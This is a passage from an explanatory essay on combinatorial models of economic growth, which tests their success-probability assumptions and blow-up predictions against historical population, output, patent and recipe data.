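Combination alone therefore doesn't produce Jones's steady growth. If the number of researchers stops rising and φ is 0, N increases by a constant amount each year. Under an exponential tail, productivity does too, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Similarly, in Kortum's model, an economy without growth in population or skills ends up with no research and no growth.

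The condition on φ also rules out runaway growth in N. With a fixed number of researchers, Jones's equation has the same form as the pair model with a decline exponent θ of 2 − φ, so assuming that φ is below 1 is the same as assuming that θ is above 1. If φ were above 1, N would blow up even with a fixed number of researchers, and under an exponential tail productivity would blow up in proportion to N. Jones's result that combinatorial growth in recipes is compatible with steady growth in output therefore depends on assuming that the supply of ingredients doesn't blow up.

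Growth could continue without more researchers if the distribution of new ideas improved over time. *Innovation as a search process* suggests that researchers learn to search among more advanced technologies as the best one improves. Then the worst idea they might draw is always a fixed fraction as productive as the current best, and a constant number of researchers is enough for steady growth. Jones replies that the set of all possible technologies doesn't change. The smartphone had to come after radio and semiconductors, but that only fixes the order in which people can evaluate recipes. Still, if better recipes tended to come later in that order, the effect on growth would be the same as if the distribution improved.

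New ingredients may also arrive more slowly over time. Of the new anti-allergic drugs from 1990 to 2010 that Teng studied, 79% recombined existing functional groups and only 13% introduced a new one. The share with new groups fell over the period, though that doesn't by itself mean that fewer new groups appeared each year. In Teng's calibrated model, recombination sustains growth even as new ingredients become rarer. Without recombination, growth in the model would fall by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero.

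## What if the limit is testing combinations, not finding them?

The pair model and the TAP equation leave out the time and money it takes to test a combination. Weitzman's example is Edison, who tried thousands of materials as light bulb filaments before finding one that worked. As the number of possible combinations explodes, there eventually isn't enough time or money to test them all.

In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy returns to the example of 100 ideas and a 1% success rate, and supposes that each test costs $1 million. US output in 2020 was $21 trillion, enough for 21 million tests a year if Americans spent money on nothing else. That would cover the sixth round of the example, which needs about 1.7 million tests, but not the seventh, which needs about 177 million. Inventors could then test only about an eighth of the new pairs, and would find about 210,000 new ideas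 instead of nearly 1.8 million.

The price is hypothetical, but a much lower one would barely delay the problem. At $1,000 per test, the same budget would cover the seventh round but not the eighth, which needs about 1.6 trillion tests.

### Weitzman's model

Weitzman starts with a stock of M useful ideas. Each period, researchers look at the new pairs, which include at least one idea from the latest round. Each new pair is a "hybrid" or "seed idea" that may prove useful. The number of hybrids, H, is the number of pairs now minus the number one period ago.

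The economy spends a share s_R of its output, Y, on research. Researchers spread this money evenly, so each hybrid gets s_R × Y/H. The success probability p is zero if they spend nothing on a hybrid. It rises with spending, but with diminishing returns, and can never exceed one. The number of new ideas per period is therefore

new ideas = H × p(s_R × Y/H)

Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, uses a convenient form for p. If x is the spending per hybrid,

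p(x) = qx/(1 + qx)

where q is the number of new ideas per unit of research spending when each hybrid gets very little. Suppose the research budget is large enough to produce 100 new ideas if hybrids were unlimited. With 100 hybrids it produces 50 ideas, with 1,000 it produces 91, and with 10,000 it produces 99. A million hybrids bring the total almost exactly to 100. From then on only more money helps, and doubling the budget brings nearly 200 ideas.

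Each new idea can pair with every one of the M existing ideas, so the number of hybrids per period is roughly M times the number of new ideas. If ideas and output both grow by 2% a year, hybrids grow by about 4% and spending per hybrid falls by about 2%. The success probability therefore falls in proportion to 1/M. This is a decline exponent of 1, the boundary between blow-up and slowing growth. The probability falls because the research budget is spread over more pairs, even if the pairs are no less promising.

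Early on, there are few hybrids and each can get ample funding, so the success probability stays near its maximum and growth accelerates as in the pair model. Once hybrids are plentiful, research adds q × s_R × Y ideas per period.

To find the long-run growth rate, let output depend on capital, K, and on labour, L, multiplied by the stock of ideas:

Y = F(K, M × L)

F has constant returns, so with a fixed workforce, doubling both capital and ideas doubles output. If people save a share s_K of output, capital rises by s_K × Y per period. When everything grows at the same rate g, each stock equals its yearly increase divided by g, so K = s_K × Y/g and M = q × s_R × Y/g. Putting these into F and cancelling Y gives

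g = F(s_K, q × s_R × L)

This is Weitzman's formula for the growth rate, as restated by Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*. If output is K^β × (ML)^(1−β), it becomes

g = s_K^β × (q × s_R × L)^(1−β)

With β at one third, doubling either q or the research share raises the growth rate by 59%.

The formula includes neither the stock of ideas nor the number of ideas in each hybrid. Combining three ideas instead of two would only make hybrids more plentiful. The success probability matters only through q, its slope when spending is very low. Because each hybrid eventually gets very little money, cheaper preliminary screening would affect long-run growth, but a discovery that made every lavishly funded project succeed would not.

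The formula's dependence on the workforce, L, is a weakness. Doubling L raises growth as much as doubling q, so a steadily growing workforce would make growth accelerate without limit. But as Kortum noted, US productivity growth didn't accelerate when research employment rose. To match that record, q would have to fall as research effort grew, so each new idea would take more work. Tsur and Zemel avoid the issue by holding the workforce constant.

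### When blow-up returns

A simpler model keeps the success probability fixed and limits the number of tests. If inventors can test R pairs per period, then

new goods per period = p × (the smaller of M²/2 and R)

In the earlier example, with 100 goods and a success probability of 1 in 10,000, the stock of goods becomes infinite at period 200 if testing is unlimited. Suppose instead that when the stock reaches 1,000 goods, inventors can test 500,000 pairs per period, just enough to cover every pair. The stock reaches 1,000 at period 180, when its growth rate has risen from 0.5% to 5%. Growth after that depends on how R changes as goods accumulate.

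| Tests per period after period 180 | Stock at period 200 | Stock at period 300 | Long-run path | If p were twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 500,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 50 new goods per period | 100 new goods per period |
| Proportional to M | about 2,700 | about 403,000 | 5% growth per period | 10% growth per period |
| Proportional to M^1.5 | 4,000 | infinite | blow-up at period 220 | blow-up at period 110 |
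| Enough for every pair | infinite | – | blow-up at period 200 | blow-up at period 100 |

With a fixed R, growth is linear. A higher success probability p adds more goods per period, but the percentage growth rate still falls towards zero. If R rises in proportion to M, growth is exponential and p determines its rate. The success probability determines a blow-up date only in the last two rows.

Testing capacity may also grow for outside reasons, such as population growth. If it grows by 1% a year, the stock of goods eventually does too. Doubling p then doubles the stock but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

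Each test yields at most one new good, so an infinite stock requires infinitely many tests. Blow-up therefore returns only if R grows more than proportionally with M, and fast enough that the integral of 1/R from the current M to infinity is finite. If R is proportional to M log M, for example, it grows too slowly. Allowing combinations of three or more goods makes no difference if they succeed as often as pairs, because inventors already have more pairs than they can test.

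R can rise fast enough if output grows faster than the stock of goods, M. In Weitzman's model the two grow together, so research spending rises only in proportion to M. Koppl and colleagues, however, multiply all of output by M, rather than labour alone. If fixed shares of output go to capital and research, capital eventually rises in proportion to M. With a capital exponent of one third, output and testing capacity then rise as M^(4/3), and the stock blows up despite the testing limit. If the stock were growing by 2% a year at that stage, it would blow up in 150 years. A testing limit therefore produces steady growth only if doubling both capital and goods does no more than double output.

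Tests could also become cheaper as goods accumulate, for instance through better instruments or AI. If output is proportional to M and the cost of a test falls as 1/√M, testing capacity rises as M^1.5, as in the third row of the table. If the cost instead rises as √M, testing capacity rises only as √M and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Clancy reports that Weitzman considered both possibilities, and that growth can lead to a singularity if ideas become easier to combine, but can halt if ideas become harder to combine and are important enough for progress.

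### Choosing how much to spend on research

Weitzman takes the shares of output that go to research and capital as given. Tsur and Zemel let a planner choose them to maximize people's total benefit from consumption over time, discounting later benefits at a rate ρ. The government taxes households to pay for research and makes the results freely available. Tsur and Zemel leave out patents and competition between inventors, so their solution describes what a well-informed government would do, rather than an unregulated market.

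The planner has to balance capital against ideas, since investment in either uses the same output. For every stock of ideas, there is one stock of capital at which an extra unit of output adds equally to future production whether it goes into capital or research. Tsur and Zemel call the line of these points the "turnpike". If an economy is going to grow and has more capital than this, it first puts all its output into research and consumes some of its capital. If it has less, it does no research until it has built up enough capital. Once either economy reaches the turnpike, it increases capital and ideas together, and the share of output going to each settles to a constant. Weitzman's fixed shares are therefore a reasonable choice in the long run, though not at the beginning.

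Lasting growth requires two conditions. The first is that the long-run return on capital, r, exceeds the discount rate. With the same production function as before, this means

r = β × [(1 − β) × q × L/β]^(1−β) > ρ

If the condition holds, the economy can grow in the long run at

g = (r − ρ)/ε

where ε, which is at least 1, measures how strongly people prefer to keep consumption steady over time. If it fails, any research is temporary and the economy eventually stops growing, even though it has plenty of untried combinations.

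The second condition is a large enough starting stock of capital. Below a threshold, the later gains don't justify the sacrifice needed to build up capital and fund research, so the planner lets the economy settle at a constant income. Privileggi (2013), in *Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, estimated this threshold numerically and found that it falls as the starting stock of ideas rises. With enough ideas, it reaches zero.

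Tsur and Zemel conclude that an injection of outside capital can start lasting growth in a poor economy that meets the first condition. Where corruption, weak property rights or an inability to use research keeps the long-run return on capital too low, outside capital cannot do this and the economy needs structural change.

Privileggi's 2010 example shows how much the success rate can matter when people adjust their spending to it. He sets β to 0.5, the discount rate to 4%, and both L and ε to 1. The first condition then holds only if q is above 0.0064. With q at 0.0124, the economy grows by 1.6% a year in the long run and devotes 14% of output to research and another 14% to capital. The table compares that case with half and twice the value of q, using his formulas.

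| New ideas per unit of research spending (q) | Long-run growth with both shares fixed at 14% | Long-run growth when the planner chooses the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0062 | 1.1% | none |
| 0.0124 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.0248 | 2.2% | 3.9% |

The planner spends a larger share of output on research when research is more productive, up to 25% in the last row, and eventually stops funding it when it is too unproductive. Halving the success rate can therefore end growth even though no goods ever disappear. The numbers are only illustrative. Privileggi chose 0.0124 because his numerical method gave reliable results only near that value, and no country spends close to 14% of its output on formal research.

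### Do combinations still matter?

Jones objects that in Weitzman's model, combinatorics "plays essentially no formal role in determining the growth rate". He finds this disappointing, given that Weitzman set out to explain growth by combination.

The formula for g bears him out, and combinations can drop out very early. In Privileggi's version, the cost of a new idea is

(1/q) × [1 + 2/(2M − 3)]

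The second term in the brackets is the extra cost of having too few pairs. It adds 12% with 10 ideas and 1% with 100. Privileggi assumes that any pair can succeed with enough spending, which makes pairs less scarce than they might be. If at most 1% of pairs could ever succeed, a similar calculation gives an extra cost of 11% with 1,000 ideas and 1% with 10,000. In that case, no amount of research spending would be enough for growth with about 100 ideas or fewer.

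Weitzman's main finding is that combinations drop out of the formula, because potential ideas are so abundant that their number stops mattering. For example, Clancy counts more than 150,000 detailed categories in the US patent office's system, which make over 11 billion pairs. Testing each pair once at $1 million would cost more than five centuries of US output at its 2020 level.

Combinatorics also explains why researchers don't run out of things to try. According to Tsur and Zemel, other growth models get steady growth by restricting how research produces knowledge. In Weitzman's model, the supply of hybrids keeps growing, so a shortage of them doesn't raise the cost of an idea. This doesn't guarantee that the untried hybrids are any good. For that, Weitzman has to assume that the relationship between spending and success stays the same as ideas accumulate, and the number of combinations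 is no evidence that it does.

Combinations play a larger part in Jones's model, where researchers evaluate every recipe their ingredients allow. As Clancy points out, this produces steady growth only if most of the evaluation is nearly free. If every recipe cost a fixed amount to test, progress would slow down, because spending could grow only exponentially while the number of recipes needed for each further improvement would grow faster.

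Clancy suggests that inventors might work in two stages, first sorting through combinations at almost no cost and then spending money to develop the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work this way. One night, when black coffee had kept him awake, he felt ideas collide until pairs locked together, and by morning he had only to write out the results. He thought that useless combinations hardly ever entered an inventor's mind. If he was right, the number of tests that cost money is a poor guide to how many combinations people have in effect considered.

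Researchers may not always be able to sort through combinations for free. Clancy describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers become less able to search through combinations as they multiply. Progress is then limited by researchers' attention, rather than by research money as in Weitzman's model. At first, more combinations lead to more valuable discoveries, but eventually additional ones make no difference. In the model, progress slows but never stops. Clancy suspects that the world eventually becomes too complicated for free sorting, and that long-run progress will then depend on how quickly people can increase the resources they use to search.

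## Does the historical record show a combinatorial takeoff?

The simpler combinatorial models predict a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and the history of technology looks roughly like that. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Weitzman noted the resemblance in passing. The resemblance is hard to test because, as ProSocial World acknowledges, nobody knows how many goods existed at any past date. Researchers have instead fitted the models to world output, world population, lists of historical milestones and patents.

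### World output since AD 1

Koppl and colleagues fitted their model to world output from AD 1 to 2015. They start with output of $183 billion in 2011 dollars, 170 million people and either 50 or 88 goods. People save a quarter of output, and either 6% of capital or none wears out each period. The overall success rate, P, is about 0.0006. For a combination of i goods, they divide P by (6i)², and they rule out combinations of more than four goods. A given pair therefore has about a 4 in a million chance of succeeding each period, and a given set of four has about a 1 in a million chance.

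The economist Abigail Devereaux matched the output data almost perfectly with this model "after adjusting the parameter values appropriately", in ProSocial World's words. But the printed values do not produce a takeoff lasting two millennia, at least if each step is a year. With 50 goods, the first step works out as follows.

| Goods in the combination | Possible combinations | Chance relative to P | New goods in the first step |
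|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1/36 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 1/144 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 1/324 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 1/576 | 0.240 |
| Total | | | 0.28 |

At this rate the stock reaches 100 goods after about 54 steps and passes a million around step 65. In the continuous-time version of the model, the stock becomes infinite after about 60 periods. If the stock starts at 88 goods, it passes a million at step 16.

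Several changes would move the takeoff to the right date. Each step could last about 30 years, and Koppl and colleagues may have stretched the steps to fit the calendar, since the caption to the graph of goods describes it as "scaled from 0 to 2015". But 6% is a normal rate for capital to wear out in one year, not in 30, and with 88 starting goods each step would have to last more than a century. With yearly steps, either P would have to be about 0.000018 instead of 0.0006, or the world of AD 1 would have to contain only about 15 goods. Changing the largest allowed combination doesn't help, because a limit of three goods gives blow-up after about 600 periods and a limit of two after about 9,000.

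The 2023 book *Explaining Technology* doesn't seem to resolve the mismatch. Diamond reports that it uses the same P, the same formula for larger combinations and the same limit of four goods.

A misprint or an unstated step length could explain the discrepancy without damaging the theory. Even so, a good fit to output would be weak evidence for the theory, because the stock of goods, M, needs to grow only modestly to produce it. Koppl and colleagues report that world output per person in 2008 was 11 to 17 times its level before the Industrial Revolution. In their model, output per person rises as M^1.5 if capital keeps pace with output, so M needs to rise only five- to sevenfold, from 50 goods to between 250 and 330. The rest of the rise in total output comes from population, which grew about 43-fold. Koppl and colleagues put historical population estimates into the output equation instead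 of modeling population.

If P is lowered so that yearly steps fit and the stock reaches 290 goods in 2015, the calibration also implies that the stock is then growing at about 3% a year and becomes infinite about ten years later. World output has shown no sign of such a takeoff. Koppl and colleagues say they set out to explain the past, not to predict the future, though they mention evidence for a singularity around 2050.

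### The population curve that ended in 2026

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, reasoned that people who can communicate are able to cooperate against nature, so a larger population may grow faster instead of running short of resources. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation as

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

where N is the number of people and a is a constant. The best fit had k close to 1, which makes this the pair model with people in place of goods. The fitted curve was

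N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
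| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For three decades the population was larger than the curve predicted. A 1987 follow-up paper, listed by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots later data against the curve, puts the break from the curve at around 2000.

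Population growth had already peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, and it has since fallen below 1%. The slowdown took decades to show in the totals because the population had started above the curve. The world had a little over 8 billion people on the day its population was supposed to become infinite.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* quoted von Foerster's half-joking prediction that humanity's great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death." The prediction rested on a hyperbolic fit to almost two thousand years of data, which makes it a useful warning about such fits.

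### Newer fits and their dates

Bellina and colleagues fitted combinatorial models to several historical series in 2025. The table compares their blow-up dates with the older ones.

| Series | Fitted by | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| World population | von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | 2026 |
| World population | Bellina and colleagues, 2025 | 2084 |
| World output | Bellina and colleagues, 2025 | 2048 |
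| Two lists of milestones | Bellina and colleagues, 2025 | 2058 and 2016 |
| US patents | Solé and colleagues, 2014 | 2027 |
| US patents | Bellina and colleagues, 2025 | none |

One of the dates had passed nine years before the fits were published. The new population date is 58 years later than the old one, though both come from the same kind of curve. Bellina and colleagues warn that such dates are almost impossible to estimate reliably because they depend heavily on where the data stop. By their account, Charlemagne, with population data up to AD 800, would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead.

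The fitted curves follow the broad historical trend but overstate current growth. A population that follows 1/(2084 − t) would have grown by 1.7% in 2025, about twice the actual rate. The output curve has the form 1/(2048 − t)², which implies growth of almost 9% in 2025, when world output grew by about 3%.

The output equation doesn't come from counting combinations of goods. Bellina and colleagues assume that output, Y, grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, N. They then use an observed regularity, that output has risen roughly as the square of population, to replace N with √Y:

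dY/dt = c × Y × N, which becomes dY/dt = c × Y^(3/2)

where c is a constant. If output really were proportional to the square of population, both would become infinite on the same date. The fitted dates are 36 years apart, so at least one of the curves, or the link between them, must be wrong.

The output data look doubtful too. Bellina and colleagues call the series GDP per person in one place and GDP in others, and its 2018 value is about thirty times actual world GDP. They may have added up GDP per person across countries. Multiplying every value by thirty would not change the blow-up date, but a sum of GDP per person across countries could grow at a different rate from world output.

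Their population model has a different weakness. They justify the N² term by saying that reproduction involves pairs of people. The number of possible pairs does rise with the square of the population, but the number of couples rises only in proportion to it. People in a country of 100 million don't have ten times as many children each as people in a country of 10 million.

The milestones are harder still to interpret as combinations. The longer list has 27 events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, including the first flowering plants and the fall of Rome. It is unclear how earlier events combine to produce later ones. People who compile such lists also probably remember recent events in more detail, which makes history seem to speed up. The dates look wrong too. The list puts the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor 50 years before 2020, in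 1970, but they date from 1953 and 1947. The ages make more sense if they count back from about 2000, in which case the blow-up date for this list should be 20 years earlier.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave a different explanation for hyperbolic population growth in a 1993 article, *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his model, a larger population has more ideas simply because it contains more potential inventors. Suppose that each person has the same chance of improving technology by a given percentage, and that everyone can use the result. If A is the level of technology and N is population, then

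growth rate of A = c × N

where c is a constant. For most of history, better technology allowed more people to live off the same land and left average income near subsistence. If population therefore grows in proportion to the growth rate of technology, with b as the constant of proportionality, then

dN/dt = bc × N²

This is again the pair model's equation, but Kremer's explanation doesn't involve any combinations. Each idea could come from an inventor working alone. A hyperbola fitted to world population is therefore equally consistent with Kremer's explanation and with a model of paired goods, and more precise population data wouldn't help to choose between them.

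Output data don't help much either, because nobody observes M, the number of goods. A modeller can get a steeper curve by assuming that output depends more strongly on M or by allowing larger combinations. Koppl and colleagues also take part of their population series from Kremer's article, so their fit partly depends on his estimates.

Separating the explanations requires cases where the number of people and the number of goods differ. Kremer used a natural experiment that began at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. He argued that their technology had been similar until then, so the larger regions, with more potential inventors, should have moved ahead. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had roughly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia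 about 0.03. Tasmania had some of the simplest technology of any known society, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

If every region started with the same goods and the same success probability, the TAP equation would predict the same path for all of them, apart from luck. The equation could explain the ranking if larger regions started with more goods, or if more people meant more attempts and so a higher P. With the second change, population drives growth, as in Kremer's model. But the experiment has only five cases, and they also differ in climate, crops and animals.

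The slowdown after the 1960s is further evidence for a feedback that runs through people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets out a broader version of Kremer's explanation. Over the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, all of which raised output again, so growth accelerated. During the demographic transition, however, richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a larger population and this part of the feedback stopped.

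According to Davidson, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Growth of 2% a year over that period makes people almost 20 times richer. If income were proportional to the stock of goods, M, in the pair model with a fixed success probability, the growth rate would also have risen almost 20-fold, to nearly 40% a year. For growth to stay at 2%, the success probability would have to fall in proportion to 1/M, a decline exponent of 1.

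Koppl and colleagues mention the demographic transition but apply it only to population. Their equation for new goods doesn't depend on the number of people, so fewer births can't slow invention. A combinatorial model with a limit on testing does better, because the number of inventors or the research budget then determines how many combinations people try. That model could produce both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed. But the supply of inventors would drive most of this, as in Kremer's model, and we couldn't tell from the history of output alone whether combinations mattered.

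### A patent curve with a date in 2027

Patents come closer to a direct count of inventions. In the 2014 version of their work, Solé and colleagues plotted the yearly number of new US patents against the total number so far, N, for 1835 to 2010. They found three phases, each with the form

dN/dt ∝ N^β

During the Industrial Revolution, β was about 1, so growth was exponential. From then until roughly the 1990s, β was about 1/2, so growth was slower than exponential and the yearly number of patents rose by a constant amount each year. The paper links this period to the two world wars and the Great Depression. In the last phase, which it associates with the Internet, β was well above 1, so the curve would reach infinity in a finite time.

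To find the date, they tried a range of years, fitted the rest of the curve for each and kept the best-fitting year, 2027. In their model's notation, where β = 1 + z, the fit gave z of about 1.14, close to 1, the value for pairs.

The text gives a third exponent of about 2, close to the 2.1 that the fit implies, but the graph's caption gives 3/2. Both values lead to blow-up, but at different times. The fitted curve was growing by about 5% a year in 2010. If growth had accelerated from there with an exponent of 3/2, blow-up would have come around 2049. It is also unclear whether the fit used data from 1950 onwards, as a caption indicates, or from 1980 onwards, as the text indicates. Solé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the period is "far from simple", because the economy and the patent office's policies affect the counts.

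Patent numbers since then have not followed the curve. The US patent office issued patent number 8 million in 2011 and number 12 million in 2024, an increase of 50%, or about 3% a year. On the fitted curve, the total would have more than quadrupled over those years, to well over 30 million. The curve becomes infinite in 2027, which would require growth of almost 90% a year by the start of 2026.

Solé and colleagues left the 2027 date and the three phases out of the version they published in 2016. In that version, ageing can prevent blow-up. Bellina and colleagues fitted US patent data from 1900 onwards and found exponential growth without blow-up.

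The TAP modellers also compared their model with patent citations. The physicist Sergi Valverde counted each US patent's descendants, meaning the later patents that cite it directly or through other patents. The number of descendants followed a power law with a slope of 1.30. ProSocial World reports that simulations of the TAP equation gave slopes between 1.10 and 1.35, depending on the parameters. The match supports the idea that inventions build on earlier ones, but the test was easy to pass because the simulated range is so wide, and the match doesn't show that growth accelerates. Citations are also an imperfect record of which inventions built on which. Diamond cites a study in which patent examiners, not inventors, had added about 40% of them.

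### More patents, but steady growth

Jones uses patents to test a different prediction, about how many valuable ideas appear each year. He counts an idea as valuable if it beats the best of the K recipes that researchers have evaluated so far. Because the average chance of that is 1/K, the formula is:

valuable ideas per year = (dK/dt)/K

In Kortum's model, K grows at a constant percentage rate, so this number is constant. In Jones's model, K = 2^N, where N is now the number of goods whose recipes researchers have evaluated, and the formula becomes

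valuable ideas per year = 0.69 × dN/dt

If N grows exponentially, so does the yearly number of valuable ideas, though each one is a smaller improvement in percentage terms.

Kortum had good reason to want a constant number of patents, since the patent office granted about 40,000 to US inventors in 1915, in 1950 and in 1985. By 2019 US inventors received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones considers the total more relevant, since a country can use ideas from anywhere. He calculates that in Kortum's model, where improvements keep the same average size, the rise in patents would have made economic growth eight times as fast, which didn't happen.

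Changes in patent law may have led people to patent ideas that they would once have left unpatented. Jones therefore looks at other measures:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough patents | 1900 to 1980 | about 4 times as many per year |
| Breakthrough patents | 1950 to 2002 | 3.9% growth a year |
| Breakthrough patents without computers and electronics | since 1950 | 2.0% growth a year |
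| Patents in 129 technology classes | 1950 to 1990 | growth in 121 classes, 3.6% a year on average |
| Academic publications | 1970 to 2020 | 3.3% to 4.4% growth a year |

Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Inventors would probably have patented such ideas under the old rules too, so this measure should be less sensitive to changes in the law. The technology classes that shrank were mostly in declining or relocated industries, such as leather and railways.

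These figures are evidence against a constant flow of valuable ideas, but they don't show smooth exponential growth either. Breakthrough patents rose until the end of the 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War, stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then increased about eightfold by 2002. Income per person didn't follow these swings, and Jones suggests that long delays and measurement problems must partly explain why. The flat periods are closer to Kortum's prediction, and the sharpest rise coincides with the legal changes and the spread of computers.

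The evidence does more to distinguish Kortum's model from Jones's than to show that combinations drive growth. In the simplest version of Jones's model, each researcher produces a constant number of valuable ideas, so the total rises only as fast as the number of researchers. Any model with this feature would predict the same rise in patents. Jones cites a finding that patents per person were roughly stable from 1930 to 1990, as this simple version predicts, and have risen since.

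A rising patent count doesn't indicate blow-up, since steady growth of 3% or 4% a year is only exponential. Patent counts also leave out the combinations that people tried and abandoned, so a rise could come from more attempts or a higher success rate.

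## How often do real combinations succeed?

Most of the success probabilities in the combinatorial models are guesses, or values that modellers chose to fit a date. Measuring one would take three counts for each size of combination: how many were possible, how many people tried, and how many of those worked. For pairs, the chance of success in a given year is

p = share of possible pairs that someone tests × share of tests that succeed

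The decline exponent, θ, depends on how both shares change as goods accumulate.

To measure the share of tests that succeed, researchers could test random pairs from a list of early components, then random pairs from a later list ten times as long. If 1% of the early pairs and 0.1% of the later ones worked, θ would be 1. In that case, researchers could estimate θ to within about 0.12 by finding 100 successes in each group, which would take about 110,000 tests. A robotic laboratory could feasibly do this for chemicals. For technology in general, it is hard to define a random pair or a success.

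Existing records are a poor guide to how often combinations succeed because they mostly list successes. US patents require an invention to be new, non-obvious and useful, so a failed combination leaves no patent. Drug companies may screen millions of molecules to find a few worth patenting, and Teng warns that a leading industry database may miss candidates that fail this early screening. Published lists of drug combinations have the same gap. In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) used a list of 1,363 known therapies that combine some of 901 drugs. Those drugs form 405,450 pairs, so at most about one pair in 300 is a known therapy, but the list doesn't show how many of the other pairs anyone has tested.

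### Recipes, words and software

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) come closest to a direct count in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*. They took lists of finished products and worked out which ones people could make from a limited set of components. The lists contain 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made from 993 development tools.

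With words, the failures are known too, because any set of letters that doesn't spell a word is a failure. The 26 letters form about 67 million sets, and at most one in 850 spells a word. Recipes are closer to technology, but a combination with no recipe may be untried rather than a failure. In a preprint of the same study, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) give recipe counts by number of ingredients for cocoa and cayenne in a small kitchen of 127 ingredients. Dividing these counts by the number of possible combinations gives rough success rates.

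| Ingredients in the recipe | Possible combinations with cocoa (or cayenne) | Cocoa recipes | Cocoa success rate | Cayenne recipes | Cayenne success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 | 22 | 1 in 6 | 1 | 1 in 126 |
| 3 | 7,875 | 37 | 1 in 213 | 18 | 1 in 438 |
| 4 | 325,500 | 16 | 1 in 20,000 | 12 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 5 | about 10 million | 8 | 1 in 1.3 million | 8 | 1 in 1.3 million |

These rates are slightly too high, because a few sets of ingredients make more than one recipe. From three ingredients upwards, each extra ingredient makes success 46 to 96 times rarer. That corresponds to a size penalty, α, of 0.01 to 0.02, close to the 0.01 that Steel and colleagues picked for their example.

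The average size of a recipe gives a second estimate of α. *Variety, Complexity and Economic Development* (2019) shows that, in a model of countries' products with the same kind of penalty, average product size rises linearly with the number of components. In the full kitchen of 381 ingredients, cocoa recipes have 7.2 ingredients on average and cayenne recipes have 10.6. If the penalty is constant, these averages imply an α of about 0.017 for cocoa and 0.026 for cayenne.

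Large combinations therefore matter a lot in cooking, despite the penalty. The small kitchen has a third of the ingredients but can make only 597 recipes, about 1% of the total. Tripling the ingredients multiplies the number of recipes by 95, but would multiply the number of pairs by only nine.

If ingredients arrive in random order, we can't estimate θ from the same data by checking whether success rates fall as the kitchen grows. Fink and colleagues proved that the expected success rate for recipes of a given size then stays constant. A recipe with c ingredients is possible in a smaller kitchen only if all c of them are there. The chance of that equals the number of sets of c ingredients in the small kitchen divided by the number in the large one, so the expected number of recipes of each size shrinks by the same factor as the number of possible combinations.

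This holds for any list of products, so it is not evidence that θ is 0 in real life. But it shows that when the list of workable products is fixed, θ can differ from 0 only if the order of discovery is not random, with the most useful components tending to come early or late. With software, someone who always adds the tool that is most useful at that moment can at first make about ten times as many products as someone who adds the tools that will be most useful in the end. Later, the second person overtakes the first. If inventors behave like the first person, success rates start high and then fall. If the success rate of pairs fell tenfold while the number of tools rose tenfold, θ would be 1.

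The cocoa and cayenne counts show how easily a small sample misleads. The share of ingredients that pair with cocoa falls from 17% in the small kitchen to 14% in the full one, which implies a θ of about 0.2. For cayenne, the share rises from 0.8% to 5%, which implies a θ of about −1.7. Neither estimate is meaningful, because the ingredients are in alphabetical order.

Small kitchens are also a poor guide to large combinations. Fink and colleagues used the small kitchen's recipes to predict how many recipes the full kitchen could make with cayenne and with cocoa. They correctly predicted that cayenne would overtake cocoa, but their estimates of 3,569 cayenne recipes and 1,485 cocoa recipes were far below the actual 7,950 and 4,801. No cayenne recipe in the small kitchen has more than eight ingredients, while some in the full kitchen have 31.

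### Products that become components

In these kitchens a finished dish never becomes an ingredient. Fink and Teimouri tested what changes when combinations can become components. They replaced a combination of components, wherever it occurred, with a single new component, then checked whether a random basket of a given size could make more products.

Their smallest example has the letters a, b, c and d, which make ten words if order and repetition don't matter. If "ad" becomes a component, someone who draws one component at random can make 0.8 words on average instead of 0.25. Someone who draws two can make 1.6 times as many words as before. With three or more, the average falls, because "ad" takes a place that a more useful letter could have filled.

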